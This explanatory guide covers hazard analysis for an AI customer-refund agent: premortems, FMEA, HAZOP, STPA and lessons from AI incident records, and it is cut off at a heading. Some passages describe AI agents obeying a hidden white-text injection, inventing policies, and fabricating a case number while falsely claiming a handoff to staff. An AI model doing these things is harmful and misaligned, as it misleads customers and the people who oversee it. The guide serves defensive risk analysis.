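| 5–7 | The warehouse manager reads out the prompt |
| 7–15 | Everyone writes in silence |
| 15–35 | Each person in turn reads out one reason, and nobody argues |
| 35–40 | Each person puts three stickers on the failures that worry them most |
| 40–57 | The group works out changes for the three failures with the most stickers |
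| 57–60 | The warehouse manager reads back each change, with its owner and deadline |

The prompt is:

> It is six months after release. The refund agent has failed so badly that we have switched it off and are writing to customers to apologise. Write down every reason you can think of for the failure. For each one, say what the agent did, whom it harmed, and what we did or failed to do that allowed it. Include at least one case where the agent wrongly paid a refund and one where it wrongly refused one.

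The word "we" is meant to counter the habit of blaming outside causes, although nobody has tested whether it does. The last sentence adapts an idea from a premortem prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which has a forecasting language model imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low. Without a similar instruction, a company worried about fraud might think only of refunds it shouldn't have paid. Anyone who runs out of ideas can try asking "Who is glad we failed?", a question from MITRE's *Premortem Instructions* (2018).

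The seven participants might produce about 20 different reasons, including these six:

| Written by | Why the agent failed | Change to the plan | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend from the other shop | Customers posted back empty boxes, and the agent paid as soon as the courier scanned them | The payment tool holds refunds on returns over $50 until the warehouse has opened the parcel | Finance manager |
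| Product manager | The agent refused people with a legal right to a refund, because its prompt contained only company policy | A lawyer checks the policy, and every refusal includes a link to a member of staff | Product manager |
| Founder | Refunds went wrong on a Saturday, and the only person who could stop them was on a plane | Three people can stop refunds, and each practises doing it | Lead engineer |
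| Finance manager | Customers disputed a charge with their bank, got their money back, and then got it again from the agent | The payment tool rejects any order with an open dispute | Finance manager |
| Lead engineer | The order database went down, and the agent told customers that their orders did not exist | When a lookup fails, the software sends a fixed apology and the model writes nothing | Lead engineer |
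| Support assistant | The agent promised that a courier would collect parcels the next day, but nobody had booked one | Staff handle all emails about collections until the agent can make bookings | Support lead |

The first three get the most stickers, so the group settles those changes during the meeting. Owners of the other three bring their proposals to a second meeting a week later, and all six changes have to be working before release.

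The assumption behind each failure should also go into the assumptions table. The company had assumed, without writing it down, that a parcel on its way back contains the goods. The finance manager now owns that assumption, and its signpost is more than one empty box in every 100 returns the warehouse opens.

A founder with no colleagues can still do the exercise. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. But the study had only 43 participants, and confidence isn't the main thing a founder would want to know. Someone working alone also can't hear about empty boxes from a friend who has opened hundreds of returned parcels.

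### How a session goes wrong

A dominant manager can spoil the exercise even after everyone has written in silence. If the founder answers the first three reasons with "we've dealt with that", the next person will probably skip the awkward item on their list. The warehouse manager should allow no replies until every reason is on the board. Klein has the project manager read first, which works well if that manager opens with a serious mistake of their own. A founder likely to open with something trivial should go last, or the warehouse manager can collect the papers and read them out without names.

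The causes people give can also be too vague to act on. McDermott advises asking people to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management". For an AI product, the equivalent is "the model hallucinated", which doesn't identify anything to fix. The cause given in the support assistant example includes what the agent promised and why the promise was false, so the support lead can act on it.

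Teams can also find good answers and then not change the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members at the start of a year-long project. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. Each change to the refund agent therefore needs one named owner and a deadline, and cutting a feature has to be an acceptable change. For example, the company could release the agent without letting it handle returns.

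That is much harder once the launch date is fixed. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who liked the method but guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted would lead people to make useful adjustments rather than abandon the plan. If the refund company has already announced 1 March and the warehouse check takes six weeks to build, the team will be tempted to call the check an improvement and leave it for April. The EFCOG report recommends holding the session early, when people know enough about the plan to criticise it but haven't yet committed to steps they can't reverse. A company that has fixed its date should at least agree, before anyone starts writing, which kinds of failure would postpone the release.

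Even a well-run premortem will miss some risks. The EFCOG report covers 39 premortems at Savannah River, a US nuclear site. They took about three hours each and produced an average of 32 risks. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. The teams found the other 26% only later, when they went through each project one activity at a time. The premortems went first, so they had the best chance of finding the obvious risks, and the report has no comparison group.

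## Analysing the system part by part

A premortem depends on what people happen to think of. Engineers also have stricter methods that take a team through the whole system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each part of a system could fail. In a guideword study, the team asks how each flow of material or data could differ from what the designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team asks which commands could cause harm even if every part is working.

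All of these methods start with a diagram of the system. The diagram for the refund agent fits on one page. It has boxes for the customer, the model, the order lookup, the payment tool, the payment firm and the support staff, and an arrow for everything that passes between them.

### FMEA

The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and aerospace firms, carmakers and hospitals later took it up. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps. The team lists what each part has to do and the ways it could fail to do it. For each failure mode, it writes down the causes and the effects, both on that part and on the whole system. It then gives three ratings, usually from 1 to 10:

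- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection is how hard the failure would be to notice, so a 10 means that almost nobody would notice it.

The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Finally, the team proposes changes, usually starting with the highest RPNs.

The ratings are of little use unless the team agrees beforehand what each number means. Suppose the refund company gives a severity of 2 to a nuisance, 4 to a wrong payment that staff can correct, and 9 to a danger to someone's safety. An occurrence rating of 2 means about once a year, 5 means 50 times a month, and 9 means 1,000 times a month. A detection rating of 5 means staff would notice about half the cases, and 6 means slightly fewer. The table below gives invented ratings for the agent as the company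 first designed it, when the lookup tool still returned home addresses.

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The agent refunds the wrong order | The customer has two recent orders, and the email doesn't say which one it is about | The customer gets the wrong amount | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
| Model | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email | White text on a white background asks for the address on someone else's order | A stranger learns where a customer lives | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
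| Model | The agent invents a returns policy | The prompt doesn't mention receipts | Customers waste time looking for receipts they don't need | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |

Each row suggests a change. When a customer has two recent orders, the software could ask them to choose one. Removing home addresses from the lookup tool prevents the leak. The prompt could state that customers don't need a receipt.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

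Many teams don't work through the whole table. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used FMEA. It reports that teams usually set a cut-off and treat every failure mode with a higher RPN as high-risk. If the refund company set its cut-off at 100, it would fix the mix-up between orders but not the leaked address.

The other two rows have the same RPN of 90 (9 × 2 × 5 and 2 × 9 × 5), even though one failure could kill a customer and the other makes people look for a receipt.

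Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they are only rankings, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating has no clear meaning. Real quantities, such as counts and dollars, can be multiplied. If the agent refunds the wrong order 50 times a month and each mistake costs $25, the company loses $1,250 a month.

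As a result, only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN, and 24 different combinations of ratings produce an RPN of 60. The same small change in a rating can also have very different effects. If the team raises the severity of both the leak and the invented policy by one point, the leak's RPN goes from 90 to 100, but the invented policy's goes from 90 to 135. The trivial failure then looks much more urgent than the dangerous one.

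Occurrence ratings are especially unreliable when someone causes the failure on purpose. The company might expect a hidden instruction to work once a year, but someone who finds one that works can send it 500 times that evening.

A team can also lower the RPN without making anyone safer. An alert for unusual lookups might reduce the leak's detection rating from 5 to 2 and its RPN from 90 to 36, but if the alert goes off after the agent has sent the address, the customer is in just as much danger. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams can end up working on the RPN instead of the problem.

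It's better to sort the table by severity first and use occurrence to order the failures within each level. In a 2019 handbook, the American and German car industries also replaced the RPN with an "action priority" that indicates how much a failure needs further work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to sort the failures of AI agents, still multiplies severity by probability and exposure. But its procedure also sends failures at two severity levels to a human reviewer, so a low score is less likely to hide a severe failure.

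### Two hospital teams and one process

A team could ignore the RPN and still rely on its list of failures, so it matters whether another team would produce the same list. In a study published in 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each team found 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed 33 failures that the other had found. Their ratings also differed markedly, and they would have fixed different things first. (Developers can use an overlap like this to estimate how many failures both teams missed.)

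In their later paper, Shebl and colleagues compared the two analyses with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine incidents, which the teams had not anticipated, were omitted doses, where a patient didn't get the medicine. This was the most commonly reported failure. A senior doctor who read the analyses also noticed that neither team had listed a failure to check for allergies.

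These are small numbers, and hospital staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong, so the reports are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. They still show that both teams missed an ordinary failure. The refund company could make the same mistake by filling its table with wrong refunds and leaving out the customer whose email never gets an answer.

One remedy is to have two groups make separate lists and then combine them. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) used two independent teams of pharmacists to study how a Sri Lankan hospital dispensed medicines. The nine employees could do this on a smaller scale by having two people each fill in a copy of the table before seeing the other's.

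FMEA's main blind spot comes from examining one part at a time, so a second team wouldn't fix it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA with methods that start from an unwanted event and work back to its causes. Analysts also commonly assume that only one thing has failed and everything else is normal. The double refund doesn't fit that assumption, because a slow payment triggers it while every part works as designed. An alert analyst might still find the problem by asking what happens after a slow payment, but nothing in the table prompts that question, because a slow payment isn't a failure of any part.

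### Guideword methods

Guidewords prompt a team to consider failures it might otherwise miss. The best-known method that uses them is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI. In 1963, three people there spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a new chemical plant.

In a HAZOP, the team divides the system into sections and writes down what the designers intended each one to do. It then applies a standard list of words to that intention: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Many teams add words about time, such as "early" and "late". In a chemical plant, for example, the team combines "no" with "flow" and asks what could stop a liquid from flowing and what would happen next.

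The same words also apply to data. For the arrow from the order database to the model, the intention is that the model receives only the current record of the order the email is about before it decides on a refund.

| Guideword | What happens instead | Possible cause | Consequence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No record arrives | The customer typed the letter O instead of a zero | The agent tells a paying customer that the order doesn't exist | The software asks the customer to check the number |
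| More | The record includes private staff notes | The tool sends everything in the database | The agent tells a customer that staff consider her "difficult" | The tool sends only the fields the agent needs |
| Late | The record is several hours old | The database updates overnight | Staff refund an order by phone in the morning, and the agent refunds it again in the afternoon | The payment tool checks for earlier refunds before it pays |
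| Other than | The record of a different order arrives | The customer got one digit wrong | The agent discusses a stranger's purchases | The tool checks that the order belongs to the sender |

None of these required much imagination. The lead engineer thought of a missing record during the premortem because databases go down, but anyone applying "no" to this arrow would have thought of it too.

HAZOP suits chemical plants better than customer emails, because a plant has a detailed design that lets the team tell what counts as a deviation, while nobody designs what customers write. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for an AI coding agent partly because it assumes a clear design intention rather than an opponent trying to defeat the system. So the refund company should use guidewords on the data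 passing between its own tools, and find another way to study fraudsters. A full HAZOP is also slow, taking about 40 meetings for a medium-sized chemical plant, ideally led by a trained person from outside the design team.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a similar but quicker method. A facilitator takes the team through the system step by step, asks what would happen if something departed from normal, and follows up on the answers. At the refund company, the facilitator might ask "What if the customer replies to last year's email?" or "What if the card we are refunding has expired?"

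*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA by applying both to London clinics that monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in five and a half hours. That is about six risks per person-hour with SWIFT and fewer than three with FMEA, although the FMEA group also spent time rating the risks and deciding which deserved more analysis.

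SWIFT is therefore a quick way to get a first list, but it didn't replace the longer method, FMEA. Of its 61 risks, 17 fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, 11 partly matched one, and 33 had no match. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis, and none of those had a full match on the SWIFT list. Each group had only five people, so some of this difference may have come from the people rather than the methods.

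Both groups also missed serious problems. Earlier investigations had identified communication between the clinics and other services, particularly family doctors, as a key danger, but both lists largely omitted it. Potts and colleagues blame the diagram, which covered only the work under the clinics' direct control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinics take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

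The refund company's drawing therefore needs to include the courier, the customer's bank and the model's supplier, even though the company controls none of them. The facilitator should also keep a separate list of concerns that don't fit anywhere, and the team should return to the list before finishing. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such concerns and regularly reviewing whether the analysis should cover them.

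### STPA

Analysts using STPA instead treat an accident as a loss of control, which can happen without anything breaking. A controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something else and receives feedback about the result. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) has beginners look for four elements: the controller, the process it controls, the commands (which STPA calls control actions) and the feedback.

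The analysis starts with losses and hazards. The refund company wants to avoid a customer getting hurt, the company losing money, and a customer never receiving money that the company owes. Three hazards could lead to those losses:

- A stranger has access to a customer's details.
- The company has paid more than it owes.
- A customer with a right to a refund is still waiting, and nobody is dealing with it.

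Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system. The table below lists four of the refund agent's control loops.

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Change the refund limit or switch off automatic refunds | The refund agent | The previous day's refund total |
| Support staff | Take over a conversation | The refund agent | Complaints and a weekly sample of conversations |
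| Model | Issue refund | The payment tool | "Paid" or "error" |
| Payment tool | Send payment | The payment firm | A confirmation, if it arrives within ten seconds |

The agent takes commands in the first two rows, and its model gives one in the third. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI can have both roles in a system. They add that an AI might create a hazard even when it does exactly what its developers trained it to do.

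### One command, four ways to go wrong

The team then takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions, which are situations where giving or not giving the command would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities to check. Here they are for "issue refund":

| What to check | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't give the command | The warehouse has confirmed a return, but the model treats the customer's "thanks" as the end of the matter | The customer is still waiting |
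| The model gives the command when it shouldn't | The customer has returned nothing and is entitled to nothing | The company has overpaid |
| The model gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model pays before the customer has chosen between a refund and a replacement, so the customer gets both | The company has overpaid |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The model keeps sending the same refund after the payment firm has accepted it | The company has overpaid |

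The last check suits a continuous command, such as braking a car, better than a single payment. The table lists repeated attempts as one command that goes on too long, but an analyst could equally list them as commands that the model shouldn't give. Either row is fine, as long as the analyst records the double refund.

The team shouldn't yet ask whether a safeguard would prevent any of this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) leaves both causes and safeguards until later, and records the hazard next to each unsafe action so that the team can trace one to the other. This order helps because people tend to drop a problem once they believe someone has dealt with it. If the finance manager says "the $200 limit covers that" at this stage, the team may never list the double refund.

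The final step is to work out how each problem could come about. Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google, writing for USENIX, a computing association, in 2024, describe four kinds of scenario to look for. Two of them explain the repeated refund:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The prompt tells the model to retry after any error, whatever the cause.
- The controller gets wrong feedback or none. The payment tool reports an error when the payment is only slow.

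The other two can cause a hazard even when the model gives the right command once:

- The command never arrives. The connection drops, and the customer keeps waiting for money that the agent has promised.
- The controlled process behaves wrongly. The payment firm receives one request and pays it twice.

Each unsafe action also implies a requirement. In this case, the agent must not repeat a refund until the software has confirmed that the first one failed. The engineer can build that check into the payment tool, and the company can test it before release.

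### Missing feedback

Going through the feedback reveals another problem with the double refund. The finance manager watches the daily refund total, which the company chose as its signpost for fraud and payment errors. If that total comes from the payment tool's own records, it won't show the double refund. The tool records the slow payment as an error and the second attempt as paid, so the total goes up by only $200 when $400 leaves the company's account. Taking the total from the payment firm's records would fix this.

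Google had a much larger failure of this kind in 2021. The USENIX article describes a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program received a figure that far understated a critical service's usage, and it calculated a new quota much smaller than the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in before a reduction took effect. But nobody received notice that this reduction was pending, so it went ahead, and a significant outage followed.

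Google's engineers had paid more attention to the program's calculations than to the figures that went into them. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this is common in the systems they analyse. They also report that STPA has helped Google find hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. This is encouraging, but it is Google's account of its own programme, and it doesn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems. The article also explains the 2021 outage in hindsight and doesn't say that anyone used STPA to predict it.

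### STPA on advanced AI

Safety researchers have recently tried STPA on the systems of the largest AI developers. Carlucci and colleagues analysed an AI coding agent that works inside an AI developer and has access to the developer's own code. They had no inside information, so they modelled a generic developer from public documents. They listed six losses and eight hazards, then drew a structure with three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent.

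One of the unsafe actions they found was that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. They suggest this could happen because the team recognises the danger but has to wait for the company's approval, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. An evaluation of the model would reveal neither problem, because both depend on how quickly people receive information and act on it.

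The small company can ask the same question. Since the premortem, three people can stop refunds, but they rely on the previous day's total. If a trick starts spreading online in the morning, they won't see it in the figures until the next day. The daily cap on refunds would take effect sooner.

STPA doesn't show how likely each scenario is, and Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because they had no operating data. They also expect other analysts to draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Neither their study nor Google's account had two teams analyse the same system separately, so we can't assume that STPA gives more consistent lists than FMEA, which may look worse partly because researchers have tested it for consistency.

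STPA can also miss safeguards that weaken through ordinary use. To find these, Carlucci and colleagues used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts ask how normal variations in people's work could add up. In one of their examples, even a careful reviewer who reads the AI agent's explanation of its code before the code itself may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently. Support staff at the refund company could have the same problem if every complaint came with the agent's summary at the top. Hiding the summary until they have read the emails would help.

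### Comparing the methods

FMEA takes more work than its reputation as a simple table suggests. In published hospital analyses that reported their effort, an average of eight people attended eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. STPA can take less time for a small system. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, and the work took about 50 hours in total.

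| Method | Typical cost | Skill needed | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | About 96 staff hours in hospitals | Detailed knowledge of each part | Breakdowns of single parts, with their causes | Harm from parts that all work as designed |
| HAZOP | About 40 meetings for a medium-sized chemical plant | A trained leader and a detailed design | Missing, excessive or wrong flows | Deliberate attacks, and anything not on the drawing |
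| Structured what-if | Two hours for five people in the London clinics | A facilitator who asks good questions | Many ordinary problems quickly | Serious problems that nobody asks about |
| STPA | About 50 hours for a small programme, and weeks for a complex system | Practice in drawing control structures | Bad timing, missing feedback and unsafe interactions | Gradual decline, and which scenarios are most likely |

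These figures come from very different projects, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Practitioners who spoke to Martelaro and colleagues also complained that hazard analysis had few supporting tools and didn't fit the way modern teams develop products. For example, a company that changes its prompt every week can't spend 96 hours on a new table each time.

STPA takes the most effort to learn, but the materials are simple. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* calls it a "paper and pencil method". In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineers explain that a team can use it before anyone has written code, while the design is still easy to change. They also say that Google is adapting the full method to make it more practical for commercial software, so a small company can reasonably use a shortened version.

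### Choosing a method

The team should choose a method based mainly on what the system can do before a person checks it. If it can pay money, delete records, reveal data or send messages, the team should use STPA on those commands first. If it only drafts text that an employee reads before anything happens, a structured what-if session is a reasonable start. FMEA is worth adding when many separate parts can break down in familiar ways, or when a customer or regulator wants a record of each one. If a failure could injure someone or do irreversible damage, the team should use two methods, preferably with different people, because the hospital studies found little overlap between lists.

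The refund agent can pay money and send replies without approval, so STPA comes first. Three employees could do the minimum in an afternoon:

1. Draw the system on one page, including the people and outside companies it depends on.
2. Mark every command that moves money, reveals data or can't be undone. The refund agent has three: look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply.
3. Have two people check each command in the four ways described above, working separately, and then combine their answers. That means 12 checks each.
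4. Apply "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to the data that each command depends on.
5. Write down the worst effect of each problem in words, and deal with the gravest first. Don't multiply ratings.
6. Give each change an owner, and repeat the exercise for any command affected by a new model, prompt or permission.

The command to send a reply shows why even this short version is worthwhile. A team worried about money might skip it because it looks harmless next to a refund. But checking whether the agent could send a reply too early reveals that it could tell a customer "your refund has been paid" before the payment firm has confirmed the payment. If the payment then fails, the customer doesn't know to chase the money, and the company gets no complaint to alert it. The software should hold that sentence back until the confirmation arrives.

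## Using past incidents, checklists and AI models to find more failures

So far the refund company has asked its own staff and one friend, and used a set of guidewords. It can also learn from companies whose AI systems have failed, from researchers' lists of failure modes, and from AI models. Hardly any of this material is about refund agents, so most of the work is turning each item into a question about the company's own agent.

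### Searching incident records by function

Two public collections of AI incidents are good places to start. The AI Incident Database's *Why "AI Incidents"?* page invites product developers to look up how recent systems have "produced unexpected outcomes in the real world". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor built from news articles.

It's better to search for past incidents by the AI system's function than by the product. The OECD's records have fields for the system's business function and task, and the refund company should try "Citizen/customer service" and "Interaction support/chatbots". Searching for product words such as "refund" or "online shop" would miss incidents at an airline, a parcel firm and the maker of a code editor, whose programs, like the refund agent, answered customers on a company's behalf.

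OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) has both labels. It describes a man who died after a chatbot persuaded him to meet it in person. Few people would call that customer service, so the labels are imprecise. The case still raises the question of whether the refund company's customers can tell that a program wrote the reply.

In the AI Incident Database, the team can open a relevant case and follow its links to similar incidents, which the site picks by comparing the text. These matches are loose too. One list includes a security robot that rolled over a child, fake LinkedIn profiles and a Wikipedia bot stuck in a loop. Only the third is useful here, because the agent could get stuck in a similar loop. It could reply to a customer's out-of-office message, get another automatic reply, and continue all weekend.

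MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses a language model to classify incidents and compares several models' choices with those of human raters. A team should therefore search under more than one label before concluding that nobody else has had its problem.

### From Air Canada to Cursor

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy tickets at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused to honour the advice, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026). Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) reports that a tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.

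Anysphere, the startup behind the code editor Cursor, had a similar failure in April 2025. Its support bot, Sam, invented a policy against using Cursor on several machines. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* quotes a co-founder's correction on Reddit, "We have no such policy", but by then the story had spread. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported a wave of cancellations. Anysphere was already earning $100 million a year, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the failure.

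If the refund company had found these two cases, it would have changed its FMEA table. The team had given "the agent invents a returns policy" a severity of 2 because they pictured customers looking for receipts they didn't need. But Air Canada's invented policy gave a customer a claim to money, and Cursor's took away something customers had paid for. The table needs a separate row for each of these failures.

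The Air Canada case also shows a gap in the $200 limit. The payment tool would reject a $900 refund, but nothing stops the agent from promising one in an email. A Canadian small-claims ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a company would be unwise to rely on an argument that failed for Air Canada.

Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a mistake at Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper subscription company. A typo in an email to one customer made a price rise from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls look like a rise to $69.50 for only 24. The AI agent confirmed the wrong figure when the customer asked about it, and the company shut the agent down.

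Mitchell also reports that Facebook's support agent told a user it had passed his request to a person, gave him a case number, and later said it had made the number up. The refund company's assumption that its agent passes on every report of an injury could fail in the same way. Staff who check a weekly sample might read "I've passed this to a colleague" and move on, although no colleague had received anything.

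OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) covers the smallest operation among these cases, a single shop in San Francisco whose AI manager, Luna, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The refund agent could make an equally basic mistake about a foreign customer's currency.

| What happened | Question about the refund agent | Change |
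|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that customers couldn't get | Can the agent promise money that company policy doesn't allow? | The software inserts approved policy wording, and staff read any reply that offers more than $200 |
| Cursor's bot invented a restriction | Can the agent refuse a refund by citing a rule that doesn't exist? | Every refusal links to the published rule |
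| Who Gives A Crap's agent confirmed a typo | What does the agent do if the company's own email is wrong? | The agent takes prices only from the order database |
| Facebook's agent invented a case number | Does "I've passed this on" mean that anyone received it? | The ticket system creates the number and sends the message |
| Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan | Does the payment tool check the currency as well as the amount? | The tool refunds only in the currency of the order |

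Incident records are much better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens. The AI Incident Database under-counts problems that the public can't see. It also groups "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported, so a failure with one entry may have happened many times.

### Lists of failure modes

A list can suggest failures that haven't yet made the news. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which Bryan, Severi and colleagues published for Microsoft in April 2025, lists 27 failure modes. They interviewed outside developers, tested and reviewed existing agents, and consulted experts across the company. Ten are specific to agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17, including hallucinations and incorrect permissions, also affect other AI systems but matter more once a system can act.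 The list leaves out failures of the underlying model unless using the model as an agent adds something new to them.

Microsoft then spent a year attacking real agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, and at least two of them concern the refund agent:

- In session context contamination, someone plants information early in a conversation that affects a later decision. A customer might mention in a first email that "your colleague approved this" and ask for the money three emails later, with no single message looking suspicious.
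- In capability disclosure, the agent reveals how it works. A fraudster who learns that the warehouse opens only returns worth more than $50 will claim $49.

A company that had carefully worked through only the first list in 2025 could have missed both. The first list was still useful because it already included bypassing human approval, which was red teamers' most consistent success. But Microsoft reports that the year's work also disproved some of the list's predictions, so a team shouldn't assume that every entry is a common problem.

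The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader because it collects risks from published frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The AI Incident Database uses the same domains and lists its Air Canada record under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A team might reasonably look for the case only under misinformation and miss it.

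The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI in 2024 that lists 12 risks and suggests actions for each. The profile suits a company that has to show a large customer it has considered the standard risks, but its risk categories are too general to act on directly. For example, the refund company can't address "confabulation", NIST's word for confident false statements, until someone writes down a false statement the agent might make, such as "You have 90 days to return this".

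None of these lists mentions empty boxes or a courier that nobody booked. A long published list may make a team less likely to notice such gaps, as the shortened diagram did in the car experiment. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises developers to ask whether each entry can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

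The team should also record why it crosses an entry off. "Memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory, doesn't apply to the refund agent because the agent remembers nothing between conversations. That reason belongs in the assumptions table, since the product manager may want to add long-term memory in the spring.

### Tools that prompt for harms

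Some tools use language models to help developers imagine harms. AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023, pairs each kind of AI misbehaviour with each group of people it might affect. For each pair, it writes an unfinished scenario, which crowd workers or a language model complete by describing the harm. A scenario for the refund agent might be, "The agent wrongly refuses a refund to a customer who needs the money for rent. This harms her because…" Together, the crowd workers and the model identified a wider range of harms than either did alone.

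Farsight starts with the developer's prompt. It shows news of related incidents, then a model suggests uses, people affected and possible harms, which the developer can edit. In the trial described earlier, people listed more harms after practising with it. The models behind both tools are now several generations old. The useful idea in both tools is to identify who is affected and what the system does before considering what could go wrong.

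### How good are AI-written lists?

Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, compared model-written incident scenarios with what actually went wrong in a system that matched 28 participants for a Japanese television broadcaster. They gave 23 models the same description and asked each three times for 25 scenarios, which produced 1,725 in total. An expert then checked these against the incidents in the project's records.

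The share of scenarios that matched a real incident ranged from 9% for the worst model to 58% for the best, and the share the expert judged unusable ranged from 0% to 51%. Neither fluent writing nor a newer model predicted a good score. GPT-4o, for example, did worse than GPT-3.5. Some models' results also varied a lot across their three attempts.

These percentages should be read cautiously because one person did all the grading and the difference between useful and unusable scenarios was small. Morozumi and Hayashi praise one model for mentioning malware on the developer's home PC, but their rules exclude a scenario about the developer's home Wi-Fi as a general IT risk. They also counted scenarios instead of distinct incidents, so a model could score well by describing the same bug repeatedly. They don't report how many real incidents each model missed, which is what a safety team most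 needs to know.

Studies of AI models in industrial hazard analysis have also found many errors. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) judged only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures. For the refund company, that would mean reminding staff to be careful when the payment tool could enforce a limit instead.

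Someone should read a model's strange suggestions before deleting them, because some may be correct. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) used a model to decide which hazards could lead to which losses in examples from the *STPA Handbook*. The model claimed too many links, but some of the links that looked false were real ones that the handbook's experts had missed.

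Prompting a model more than once finds more correct answers, up to a point. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), models searched a document for the answers to an STPA exercise. As the number of prompts rose from one to four, the share of the correct answers that the models found rose quickly and then levelled off at about 92%, while the share of their answers that were correct kept falling. The 92% applies only to answers that were in the document, so it doesn't measure how many failures a model would find if nobody had written them down.

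Using AI moves much of the work from writing to checking. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) used language models to generate about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, a person would need about ten hours to check them.

### Writing the team's own list first

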